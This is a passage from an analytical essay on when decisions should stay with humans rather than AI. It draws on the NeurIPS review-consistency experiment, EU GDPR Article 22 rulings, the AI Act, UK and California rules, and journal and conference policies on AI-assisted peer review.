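All this assumes that the human decision is worth having. In 2021, the NeurIPS program chairs tested the conference's decisions by repeating a consistency experiment first run in 2014. They duplicated a random 10% of submissions and gave the two copies of each to separate committees (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Each committee had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, none of whom knew about the duplication. When the reviews went out to authors, 882 of these papers were still in the process.

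The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882, or 23.0%. For comparison, Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out how often two committees would disagree if each accepted papers at random at the average rate, 22.7%. A split happens when one accepts and the other rejects, which can occur in two ways:

P(split) = 2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) ≈ 0.351

Real committees split on 23.0% of papers, while coin-tossing committees would split on 35.1%. The 23.0% slightly understates disagreement because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the share is 26.6%.

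Most of the agreement was about which papers to reject. The two committees agreed on accepting 99 papers, while only one committee accepted another 203. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, so a rerun of the conference would have replaced about half the programme. The committees agreed even less when they were more selective. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or special mention, and only three papers were on both lists.

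Some of the splits were close calls. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might be raised or lowered, and disagreement falls to 16.0% if these close calls count as agreement. But on 24 papers, one committee was unanimous for acceptance and the other for rejection. The overall result was similar to 2014's, although submissions had grown more than fivefold.

An author who loses this lottery gets little comfort from knowing that a person ran it. One AI applying one prompt would presumably treat the two copies more consistently. But consistency isn't enough, since a conference could be perfectly consistent by accepting papers in the order they arrived. The reason the committees disagreed matters more. Cortes and Lawrence, the 2014 program chairs, concluded in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the inconsistency came from the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments.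 If so, the committees were partly disagreeing about what the field should value. An AI would end that disagreement by applying one view to every paper, and someone should answer for the choice of that view. Other splits were plainer mistakes. In 2021, one committee accepted four papers that the conference ultimately rejected for what it considered a fatal flaw. AI should help with errors like these.

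Courts and agencies also make mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. A court grants a default judgment because the defendant never responded, and staff there review as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year in debt cases. The audit covered 188 cases that debt buyers had won, all of which had already been through a human process. The court should have reduced the amount in 10% of the cases, and in 32% it should have required an amended petition before giving judgment.

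Huq goes further and argues that adding a human check to a good machine often makes things worse. Huq treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities rose too. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate.

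Huq still has concerns when human review is limited to people who lose, even though it seems that such review could only help the Catherine Taylors. He expects money, knowledge and social class to predict who asks for a review, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell honest applicants from dishonest ones, whom Huq nicknames Elizabeth Taylors. Some people who deserve help will still miss out, and some who don't will get it. He concludes that people need a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, enforceable in court, more than a right to a human one. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them.

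In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to arguments like these, which start from how bad people are at making decisions. They say decisions about human beings involve emotional and moral considerations that these arguments leave out. That is a fair point, but a claimant who was wrongly refused may not care how fully the decision took those considerations into account.

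The limits Huq sets on his own argument provide a better answer to it. His argument covers high-volume decisions with enough past data to make good predictions, and he excludes much of what courts decide at trial. His best examples are predictions, such as whether a released defendant will offend again. An agency can later check whether such a prediction was right, at least for people who were released, and calibrate the machine against the results. Conferences also have plenty of past data, but it consists of their committees' decisions, and half of the acceptances would change if the review were rerun. Nobody can calibrate a machine against a paper's true importance, because no record of that exists.

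Huq is probably correct that nobody has a general right to a human decision, and that involving a person does more harm than good for many predictions. His argument applies much less to judgments of value.

### When the person only takes the blame

As a middle course, many institutions have AI prepare the decision and a person approve it. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, because the policies assume they can, the oversight legitimises faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

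*Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes a plan for unemployment appeals in Nevada that shows how this could happen. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and the documents and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee who agrees signs the decision, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The stated aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. It's hard to see how anybody could examine a transcript and the evidence in that time. Disagreeing also takes more work than signing and draws attention to the referee. The investigations could help the agency find faults in the tool, but it would learn more if it also investigated a sample of the agreements.

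If one of these decisions is badly wrong, the referee must answer for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in which a person similarly took the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone because they protect the system by absorbing blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

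One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters and had told staff to test valves in a way that cut corners. Yet press coverage in the following weeks focused on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame stopped with them when other people had designed the control room and set their working conditions.

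Kim and colleagues cite research that seems to contradict this, finding that AI involvement shifts accountability from people to the AI and may lead to worse work. But an institution could easily end up with both effects, because someone who signs AI-written decisions all day may feel less responsible for them while the public still holds the signatory responsible. That would be the worst arrangement, since the signature would neither improve the decision nor direct complaints to anyone who could fix the cause.

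Green and Elish mainly show what the argument from accountability requires, though they might seem to undermine it. A person can answer for a judgment only if they had the time and information to make it and could disagree with the AI without penalty. If an institution can't provide these conditions, it shouldn't have a person sign the decision and call it human. It can either let the AI decide openly, in the institution's own name, or keep AI out of that decision. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should review and approve the justification before an agency adopts the algorithm.

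### Which proposals keep a human final decision

The question suggested earlier, what happens to a case if the person does nothing, sorts most current proposals fairly quickly.

Under King and Worthington's reform, an editor decides from a dossier without routine human reviews. A person still makes the final decision, because nothing happens to the paper until the editor acts. However, an editor who reads the AI review and the author's response but not the paper would be making that decision in name only.

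*Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) describes a more modest use, in which the reviewer still makes the judgment and AI expands it into review text. According to its ethics statement, this leaves open who is the author of the review and who is responsible for it. The difficulty is presumably in the expansion. If a reviewer writes that the baselines are weak and gets back a paragraph of reasons, they can answer for the claim but not for the reasons until they have checked them.

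Allen-Zhu and Xu have proposed that AI arbitrate disputes between authors and reviewers. A person still makes the final decision if the ruling only advises the area chair. If the area chair has to accept it, the AI decides the disputed point, and also the case when the whole case depends on that point. The proposal has some merit because many of these disputes are about whether a paper contains a comparison or whether a proof step follows, and an AI that reads the appendix would be an improvement on an area chair who doesn't. This reason does not apply to disputes about a paper's importance.

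When an AI decides cases and a human hears appeals, a person makes the final decision only for people who appeal. Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, reported that an Estonian team was designing an AI to decide claims of up to €7,000. The pilot would start with contract disputes, and the losing side could appeal to a human judge. The plan may never have gone ahead, but the design is attractive for courts with a long backlog. However, it relies on the loser to act. The debtors in Los Angeles lost because they hadn't responded to a lawsuit, and people in that position are unlikely to file an appeal. An AI that checked the creditor's paperwork properly could still serve them better than the present system does, but the protection would come from the AI's check, with the appeal adding little.

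Nevada's plan has the opposite problem. A person must sign every ruling, and so formally makes the final decision in every case. But with only five minutes for each case, that person would probably leave most of the decisions to the AI.

### A test for reserving a judgment

To reserve a judgment is to require that a person make it and answer for it. A whole process is usually too large a unit for this. One benefits claim can involve an income calculation, a finding about whether a witness is credible and an opinion on whether the claimant can work, and these don't all need the same treatment. Where a statute requires a human decision, that settles the matter. Elsewhere, four features of the judgment are worth examining:

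- **Stakes.** How much does the affected person lose if the judgment is wrong?
- **Reversibility.** Can they get it back, how soon, and do they have to start the process themselves? Rejection from a conference is a setback, but Cortes and Lawrence could trace where 680 of the papers rejected in 2014 ended up. A tenant can't easily undo an eviction.
- **Contested standard.** Would competent people with the same file and the same rules reach different answers?
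- **Checkable error.** Can anyone find out that the judgment was wrong, other than by asking for another opinion?

An organiser can measure the third of these by repeating on a small scale what NeurIPS did. The organiser gives each of 50 files to two people, counts the disagreements, and then lets each pair compare notes. If one person realises they missed a document, the disagreement was an error. If both have read everything and still disagree, the standard is contested.

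A reasonable rule is to reserve a judgment for a person when its standard is contested or its errors can't be checked, unless a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. When the standard is settled and errors can be checked, AI can decide in the institution's name once it has done at least as well as the staff on the institution's own past cases. Even then, a person should answer for any adverse decision if a mistake would be both grave and hard to reverse, because finding the error afterwards would be too late. Green takes a similar approach, weighing how much discretion a decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is.

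| Judgment | Stakes | Reversible? | Standard contested? | Error checkable? | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper is over the page limit | Moderate | Yes, within days | No | Yes | AI |
| A paper lacks a key comparison | Moderate | Yes, before the decision | Rarely | Yes, by reading it | A person, for now |
| A paper is important enough to accept | Moderate | Partly, at another venue | Yes | Hardly | A person |
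| A claimant's income is under the limit | High | Slowly, on appeal | Rarely | Yes, from records | AI may grant; a person refuses |
| A claimant can't work | High | Slowly, on appeal | Yes | Partly | A person |
| The length of a prison sentence | Very high | No | Yes | Hardly | A person |

The judgment about a missing comparison goes to a person only because AI still raises too many false objections, so that assignment should change when the error rate does. A person judges importance because the standard is contested, and a better model wouldn't change that. Having a person review income findings only when they lead to a refusal is open to Huq's objection that this creates new errors. An agency might accept some wrong payments to reduce wrong refusals, but it should count both.

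Reserving a judgment for a person also takes that person's time, so an institution shouldn't reserve every judgment. ICML's program chairs can answer for the conference's rules and the AI tools it allows, but they have too many papers to answer for the merits of an ordinary one. An area chair can, and the conference should name the area chair as responsible for that judgment. An agency that can spare an average of only five minutes of a referee's time per case would do better to reserve a few findings, such as whether a witness was telling the truth, and give its referees an hour for the cases that depend on them.

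## Meeting the legal tests for a human decision

An organiser must leave a decision to a person where a statute requires it, but few statutes define a human decision. Most restrict decisions made by machines, so a lawyer has to work out how much a person must do before the restriction stops applying. The European Union has had a general rule of this kind in force since 2018, and its highest court has explained in some detail how to apply it.

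### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

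In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU made it much harder for an institution to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the software produces.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When OQ asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, and OQ took the matter to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be the automated decision.

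The Court went through the three conditions in Article 22:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word. The Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- **It must be solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics from their data.
- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore had a significant effect on the applicant.

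So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is already a decision under Article 22. The Court added that the rule could fail in its purpose of protecting applicants if the score were only a preparatory step. The credit agency would owe an applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

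This shows a limit of asking what happens to a case if the person in the process does nothing, as suggested earlier. A loan application waits until the bank acts, so by that test SCHUFA was only advising. But the Court gave more weight to how banks used the scores. An organiser in the EU therefore also has to ask how much the outcome depends on the AI when the person does act.

The judgment doesn't set a threshold for "strongly". The Court also described the score as playing a "determining role", but it gave no percentage, and it took the crucial fact, which concerned only low scores, from the Wiesbaden court. Apparently a score can count as a decision even if a good score doesn't guarantee a loan.

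### A benefits officer who follows the rating

Suppose a benefits agency buys software that reads disability claims and rates each claimant as likely or unlikely to qualify. For each claim, an officer sees the rating and the file, then signs the decision. Over a year, the officers' decisions match the ratings in 98% of claims. One claimant whom the software rated unlikely to qualify receives a refusal signed by an officer.

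Two of the conditions are fairly easy to apply. Refusing a benefit has legal effects, and the software produced its rating from her personal data without human involvement. Whether the rating counts as the decision depends on how strongly the officers draw on it.

The 98% is evidence of this, though it isn't proof, because good software and good officers ought to agree most of the time. Suppose the software and an officer who never saw its rating would each get 95% of claims right, and their mistakes were unrelated. They would agree when both were right or both were wrong:

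P(agree) = (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.905

Agreement of 98% is well above that, but difficult claims may mislead both the officers and the software, which would raise the figure even if the software had no influence on the officers. A court would probably learn more from how long officers spent on each file and what they did when the rating was plainly wrong.

If the officers do draw strongly on the ratings, the agency needs one of the three exceptions. The contract exception doesn't fit, and consent is doubtful when the claimant needs the money and has nowhere else to apply. That leaves a law authorising the automated decision. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, such a law must at least let the claimant obtain human intervention, give her view and challenge the decision. Disability claims also involve health data, which Article 22 allows in automated decisions only with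 suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or reasons of substantial public interest. A law that only mentions ratings may not be enough. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about Germany's statute because it regulated the use of credit scores but not their creation.

The agency could reply that SCHUFA was different because it involved three parties. The Court's argument about a gap in protection depended on this. An agency that ran its own software could explain the ratings itself, so a court might consider only whether the officer's final decision was solely automated.

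I doubt this would help an agency whose officers just sign. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities issued guidelines on Article 22 that require human oversight to be meaningful, not a token gesture. It should come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they are the clearest official description of what Article 22 requires beyond a signature. An officer who reads the medical evidence and can refuse to follow the rating would probably meet that standard, even if she usually agreed with it.

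Article 22 also applies to favorable decisions, because granting a benefit has legal effects too. So the arrangement suggested earlier, in which AI may grant a claim and a person handles refusals, would still need a legal basis in the EU.

### Explaining an automated decision

When a decision is automated, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered how much information that requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her even suggested her credit was good.

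An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice instead held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used and how, because otherwise they can't challenge the result.

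For profiling like this, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For instance, an agency could tell a claimant that the software would have rated her likely to qualify if her file had contained a specialist's report. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an article by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox.

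The words "actually applied" could cause trouble for agencies that use LLMs, because a model can produce a fluent rationale that doesn't describe how it reached its rating. Changing one fact in the file and rerunning the model gives better evidence of what produced the rating, provided the agency does this several times, since an LLM's answers can vary between runs. The judgment concerned credit scoring and didn't address LLMs, so applying it to them is only an inference from its wording.

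A claimant has a right to this explanation only if the decision was automated. If an officer really made the decision, the claimant has to rely on other law to obtain reasons, usually the administrative law that governs the agency. An agency can therefore be in an awkward position if it denies that the software decided but can't produce an officer who knows why the claim failed.

These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending EU digital law, including the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the amendments would move Article 22 away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that an early draft from the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and according to Rudl's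 *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. The two will then negotiate, so for now the existing Article 22 applies.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The GDPR regulates what an institution does with personal data. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and places most of its requirements on those it classes as high-risk. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular set of facts, and AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. They also include AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, which would cover the disability software.

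According to Recital 61, which explains the entry on courts, AI may support judges, but final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". That is probably the plainest statement of the principle in any of these laws. However, a recital is part of the Act's preamble, so it helps with interpretation but creates no duty of its own. The Act classifies court AI as high-risk but does not ban it.

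The working duty is in Article 14. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
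- stop the system if necessary.

Article 26 also requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The officer in the example would need the power to reject a rating and some training in when to do so.

All this concerns what the overseer is able to do. An officer who knows about automation bias and has a working override button might still sign 60 files an hour without opening them. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for each case or specify how much of the file a person must read. Green's review of oversight policies, discussed earlier, found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Making them aware of automation bias seems a weak remedy when the cause is their workload.

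Under Article 6 of the Act, a system on the Annex III list may be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify, so the disability ratings would remain high-risk. A tool that summarises case files for a judge is harder to classify. Sorting documents by date seems preparatory, but the choice of which evidence to include in a summary can affect the outcome. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on this classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. Even a system exempt from the AI Act's duties as preparatory could count as making the decision under SCHUFA, because the two laws use separate tests.

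The high-risk duties do not yet apply to systems on the Annex III list. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. A court or agency buying a system now has good reason to ask for the Article 14 features anyway, since it will probably still be using the system in 2028.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

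The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The EU has roughly the same test, but only in guidelines and case law. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, an institution must consider, among other things, how far it relied on profiling to reach the decision. By that standard, the benefits agency couldn't rely on the officer's signature alone.

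The Act doesn't define how much involvement is meaningful. For example, it doesn't require the person to read the underlying evidence or to have authority to overrule the software, though it would be sensible to ask about both. The government can make regulations specifying that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count, which could make the test more certain or let a minister weaken it.

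Failing the test also has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. The GDPR prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows them if the institution provides safeguards, which include telling people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK keeps the stricter approach mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The disability ratings would therefore still face tight limits there, while an automated decision about a housing payment based on income might not.

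The British approach gives institutions less reason to pay people to sign off in name only, but it has the same weakness as the Estonian plan for small claims, because much of the protection depends on people contesting mistakes.

### Guidance for judges

Rules for judges focus more on personal responsibility than on what counts as automated. The judiciary of England and Wales, which first issued guidance on AI in 2023 and updated it in October 2025, tells judges that they are personally responsible for material produced in their name. It accepts that AI can help summarise long texts or draft emails, but recommends against using it for legal analysis. It also says judges should read the underlying documents themselves, which is more specific than anything in the UK's data protection test.

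In the tax case *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), for example, Judge Christopher McNall decided a procedural application without a hearing and disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents. He said he had checked that the summaries were accurate, and took responsibility for the decision as his own. Parties will not always learn this much, because the guidance also says judges generally needn't describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

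In interim guidance circulated in July 2025, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts cautioned against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. It also told users to review and independently verify what AI produces. Individual courts can set their own policies.

Neither text clearly distinguishes helping a judge from deciding for one. A judge who asks an AI which side has the better argument, finds the answer convincing and writes an opinion to match could truthfully deny having delegated anything. The guidance relies mostly on judges' sense of professional duty and the possibility of appeal. An appeal court can correct a bad reason that appears in the judgment, but it usually can't tell where the reason came from.

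### California's rules for insurers and employers

The most precise description of a human decision-maker's work comes from California's rules on health insurance. Since January 2025, a state law, SB 1120, has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground of medical necessity, meaning whether a patient needs a particular treatment. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that. They must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

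The law improves on "meaningful involvement" by specifying who decides, what qualifications they need and what they must look at. An inspector could ask an insurer whether the physician had opened the medical history before refusing a scan, and computer records might show the answer. A patient could also point out that a refusal ignored their doctor's recommendation. But the law doesn't specify how long the review should take or whether the physician may see the AI's recommendation first. A physician could skim all three documents and agree with the software, though even that would give the patient a little more than a signature alone.

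The law restricts only denying, delaying or modifying care, so insurers can still approve treatment automatically. The rule proposed earlier for income checks in benefits claims is similarly one-sided.

In September 2026, California added a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. It raises the same difficulty as the word "solely" in the GDPR. If an algorithm selects ten warehouse workers for dismissal and a manager approves the list in a minute, AI has not literally acted alone. Whether the workers are really protected depends on what the manager has to examine before approving the list. Employers who want to be safe could follow the medical rule's method and list the evidence, such as the worker's own explanation, that a manager must consider before dismissing anyone.

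### An AI arbitrator with a human reviewer

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's award. The American Arbitration Association and its international division, the ICDR, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. The AI summarises each side's claims and lets the parties check the summaries, then analyses the merits and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and can change it before issuing the final award.

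Formally, the AI only advises, because the award isn't final until a person approves it. In substance, the AI does most of the adjudication, since it weighs the evidence and writes the reasons before the arbitrator gives a view. An arbitrator who reads the submissions first and then compares the draft with them could still make an independent decision. One who starts with the draft and looks for mistakes is more likely to be anchored by it. Both approaches count as "review", but the first would take much longer, which would reduce the savings that make the service attractive.

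Still, I think the design is better than Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, because the parties choose it and can correct a summary before the AI relies on it.

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR would rarely help two construction companies using such a system, because it protects individuals. But the AI Act's high-risk category includes AI used in dispute resolution that has legal effects for the parties, whether they are people or companies.

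### Why journals are mostly outside these rules

A journal editor is not a judicial authority, and peer review isn't on the AI Act's Annex III list. The guidance for judges and the California laws don't apply to editors either. So a publisher can't assume that the law already requires a person to decide on papers, or that an AI-written rejection would be unlawful.

The GDPR is the most likely exception. The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them can be the candidate's personal data. An AI score for a paper with a named author might similarly be that author's personal data. Article 22 would apply only if the rejection affected the author about as significantly as a legal decision would. Rejecting one paper probably wouldn't, since the author can submit it elsewhere. Refusing a fellowship that pays someone's salary is more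 likely to. A grant funder in the EU therefore has more reason than a journal to take legal advice before letting AI scores determine who gets an interview.

Other rules can apply indirectly. A university that uses AI to evaluate job applicants comes under the AI Act's employment category, even when the material being evaluated is mostly published papers. Administrative law may also require a public research funder to consider each application properly and give reasons.

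For most journals and conferences, the binding requirements will be those in their own policies. California's medical rule is a reasonable model to adapt. A policy might say that the handling editor must be competent in the paper's field and must read the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply before rejecting it. Authors could then complain about a specific failure, such as an editor who never opened the paper, without proving how much an AI had influenced the result.

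## Setting what the AI may contribute

The law leaves most journals and conferences to write their own rules, so their policies must define acceptable uses of AI. A rule that AI may assist but not decide is too vague, because correcting a reviewer's grammar and drafting the whole review both count as assistance. Policies work better when they rule on each use separately. In rough order of increasing influence on the outcome, an AI can edit someone's language, help them understand the case, check verifiable facts, comment on their draft, write a full critique, give a score or recommend a decision.

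The order is only approximate, since a summary that leaves out a paper's main result could do more harm than a score that everyone ignores. But each step usually gives the AI another judgment that a person would otherwise make. Whoever writes the policy should know which judgment that is and what the process gains by handing it over.

### Allowing no AI at all

Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) confirmed in a November editorial that the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* still prohibits reviewers from using AI and editors from using it to assess manuscripts. Authors may use AI in their work if they disclose it.

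The ban rests partly on confidentiality. A reviewer who uploads an unpublished manuscript to a public AI platform shares it with a company that may train its models on it. The editors mention two recent disputes in which researchers raised the possibility that discoveries announced by Anthropic and OpenAI drew on the researchers' work, which both companies deny. The editors extend the ban to private and local models because a manuscript might still affect the tool's output when the reviewer later uses it for their own research, and because JCI can't verify which kind of model a reviewer used.

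The editors' other reason, which they call perhaps the most important, is that they want the reviewer's own opinion. They don't need reviewers to use a chatbot to comment on matters outside their expertise. They could run an AI review themselves if they wanted one, but for now they choose not to.

These reasons apply to different uses. The confidentiality argument is strong against public chatbots but fairly weak against a model that runs on the reviewer's own computer and keeps no record of the conversation. The argument about opinion would still hold if the tool were perfectly secure, but it hardly applies to correcting grammar. So if JCI could confirm that a tool was secure, it would have little reason to forbid language editing but as much reason as before to forbid AI critiques.

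To keep manuscripts confidential, the publisher Frontiers supplies its own assistant. According to its guidelines for handling editors, *AIRA Review Guide*, reviewers can ask an in-house chat tool any question about a manuscript. The tool shares nothing with outside systems, and reviewers may not upload the manuscript anywhere else. It offers suggested prompts for summarising the paper, extracting its claims and finding gaps. Reviewers must base their recommendations on their own expertise, and people decide the outcome.

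Keeping the manuscript secure doesn't affect how much of the reviewing the tool does, though. Finding gaps is a large part of what an editor wants from a reviewer, so Frontiers permits much more than grammar correction.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* surveyed 111 venues in May 2026 and found that 28 of 48 leading medical journals completely banned reviewers from using AI, compared with 13 of 63 AI conferences. Another 32 conferences allowed some uses, mainly help with language, and 17 had no policy. Of the 18 medical journals that allowed some use, 15 banned reviewers from uploading the manuscript.

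### ICML's two tracks

ICML's organisers wanted to keep human assessment central, but their reviewers disagreed about whether AI had any place in it. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of past reviewers. In the second, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban as reviewers and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive rule. As authors, they divided about equally between requiring the ban and allowing AI. Only 74 of the 500 people contacted replied, so even if they were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 74) ≈ 0.11). Even with that margin, either rule would have annoyed many people.

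ICML therefore ran both. Policy A banned LLMs, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spell-checkers. Policy B let reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their reviews. It didn't let them ask an LLM for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, an outline or the review itself. The matching worked as follows:

- Authors chose whether to require Policy A for their paper or to allow Policy B.
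- Reviewers stated a preference. Those who preferred A got A, while those who preferred B could get either, though the matching algorithm tried to respect their choice.
- Each reviewer had one policy for all their papers.
- Papers that required A went only to reviewers working under A. Papers that allowed B could have reviewers of both kinds.

Anyone who required Policy A, the ban on using AI in reviews, for their own paper also had to be willing to follow it when reviewing other people's papers. This seems fair, and it gave ICML reviewers for the papers that required the ban.

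Area chairs couldn't see which policy had been chosen for a paper or which one a reviewer was following. They therefore couldn't discount a review because of its track, but they also had no warning that an LLM might have helped the reviewer interpret the paper. Because the program chairs could randomise some assignments, they could run the trial described earlier, which compared the two groups' scores.

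Agarwal and colleagues admit that they can't enforce parts of the policy, such as the requirement to use LLM services that don't train on what reviewers upload. Allowing AI polishing also rules out some detection tools, since the final text may look AI-written even when the ideas are the reviewer's own. Authors could choose between the two tracks' rules, but the survey of ICML reviewers found that many on the permissive track used LLMs for prohibited purposes anyway.

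### Editing and help with understanding

Language editing is the easiest use to justify. About 70% of the reviewers ICML surveyed said they were likely to use an LLM for polishing, and Agarwal and colleagues report that about 40% would be hampered, and might stop reviewing, if they couldn't get help with writing. Authors also benefit, because clear criticism is easier to answer.

The judgment most at risk is how strongly to put a point. A reviewer might write that they weren't fully convinced by an experiment, and the AI might change this to say that the experiment fails to support the paper's main claim. An area chair would treat the second version as a much more serious objection. The reviewer can prevent this by comparing the edited text with the original, but that takes some care because the edited version will probably read better.

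ICML suggests a workflow that limits the risk by having reviewers record their own opinion before the LLM edits anything. The reviewer reads the paper and asks the LLM about unfamiliar concepts or related work. Then, outside the LLM, they write a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, their questions for the authors, and an overall judgment with three main reasons. Finally, they use the LLM to polish the text, watching for embellishments and invented content.

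Using an LLM to help a reviewer understand a paper influences the review more than it appears to. If the LLM misexplains an assumption in a proof, the reviewer may criticise the authors for something they never assumed. A reviewer who asks it for related work will base part of their opinion on what it finds. They can check whether an earlier paper it finds really overlaps, but if the LLM misses the closest one, an unoriginal idea may look new.

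ICML did not let reviewers use AI to summarise papers. In its surveys, summarisation was the next most common use after polishing, explaining concepts and searching for related work, but the organisers thought it conflicted with keeping human assessment in the process. They were probably right, because someone who asks what a symbol means still has to read the paper, whereas a summary can replace the reading, and the AI has already selected what matters. The distinction isn't very firm, since a reviewer can ask a question about every section and put together a summary from the answers. Still, the rule at least makes clear that reviewers are expected to read the paper themselves.

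### Checking verifiable facts

Even JCI uses AI to check some facts. It runs software from Proofig AI to look for duplicated or manipulated images, but only in manuscripts that authors have already revised or that editors may invite them to revise. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the journal has to trust the company's promise to keep the data private, much as reviewers would have to trust a chatbot's provider.

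Frontiers automates far more of this work. Its guide for reviewers, *How AIRA supports peer review*, describes more than 50 checks before peer review, for problems such as copied text, missing ethics statements and possible conflicts of interest, and further checks later. The software only flags possible problems, and a person with the relevant expertise decides whether there is one. Sometimes a statement flagged as missing is elsewhere in the manuscript, or in wording the software didn't recognise.

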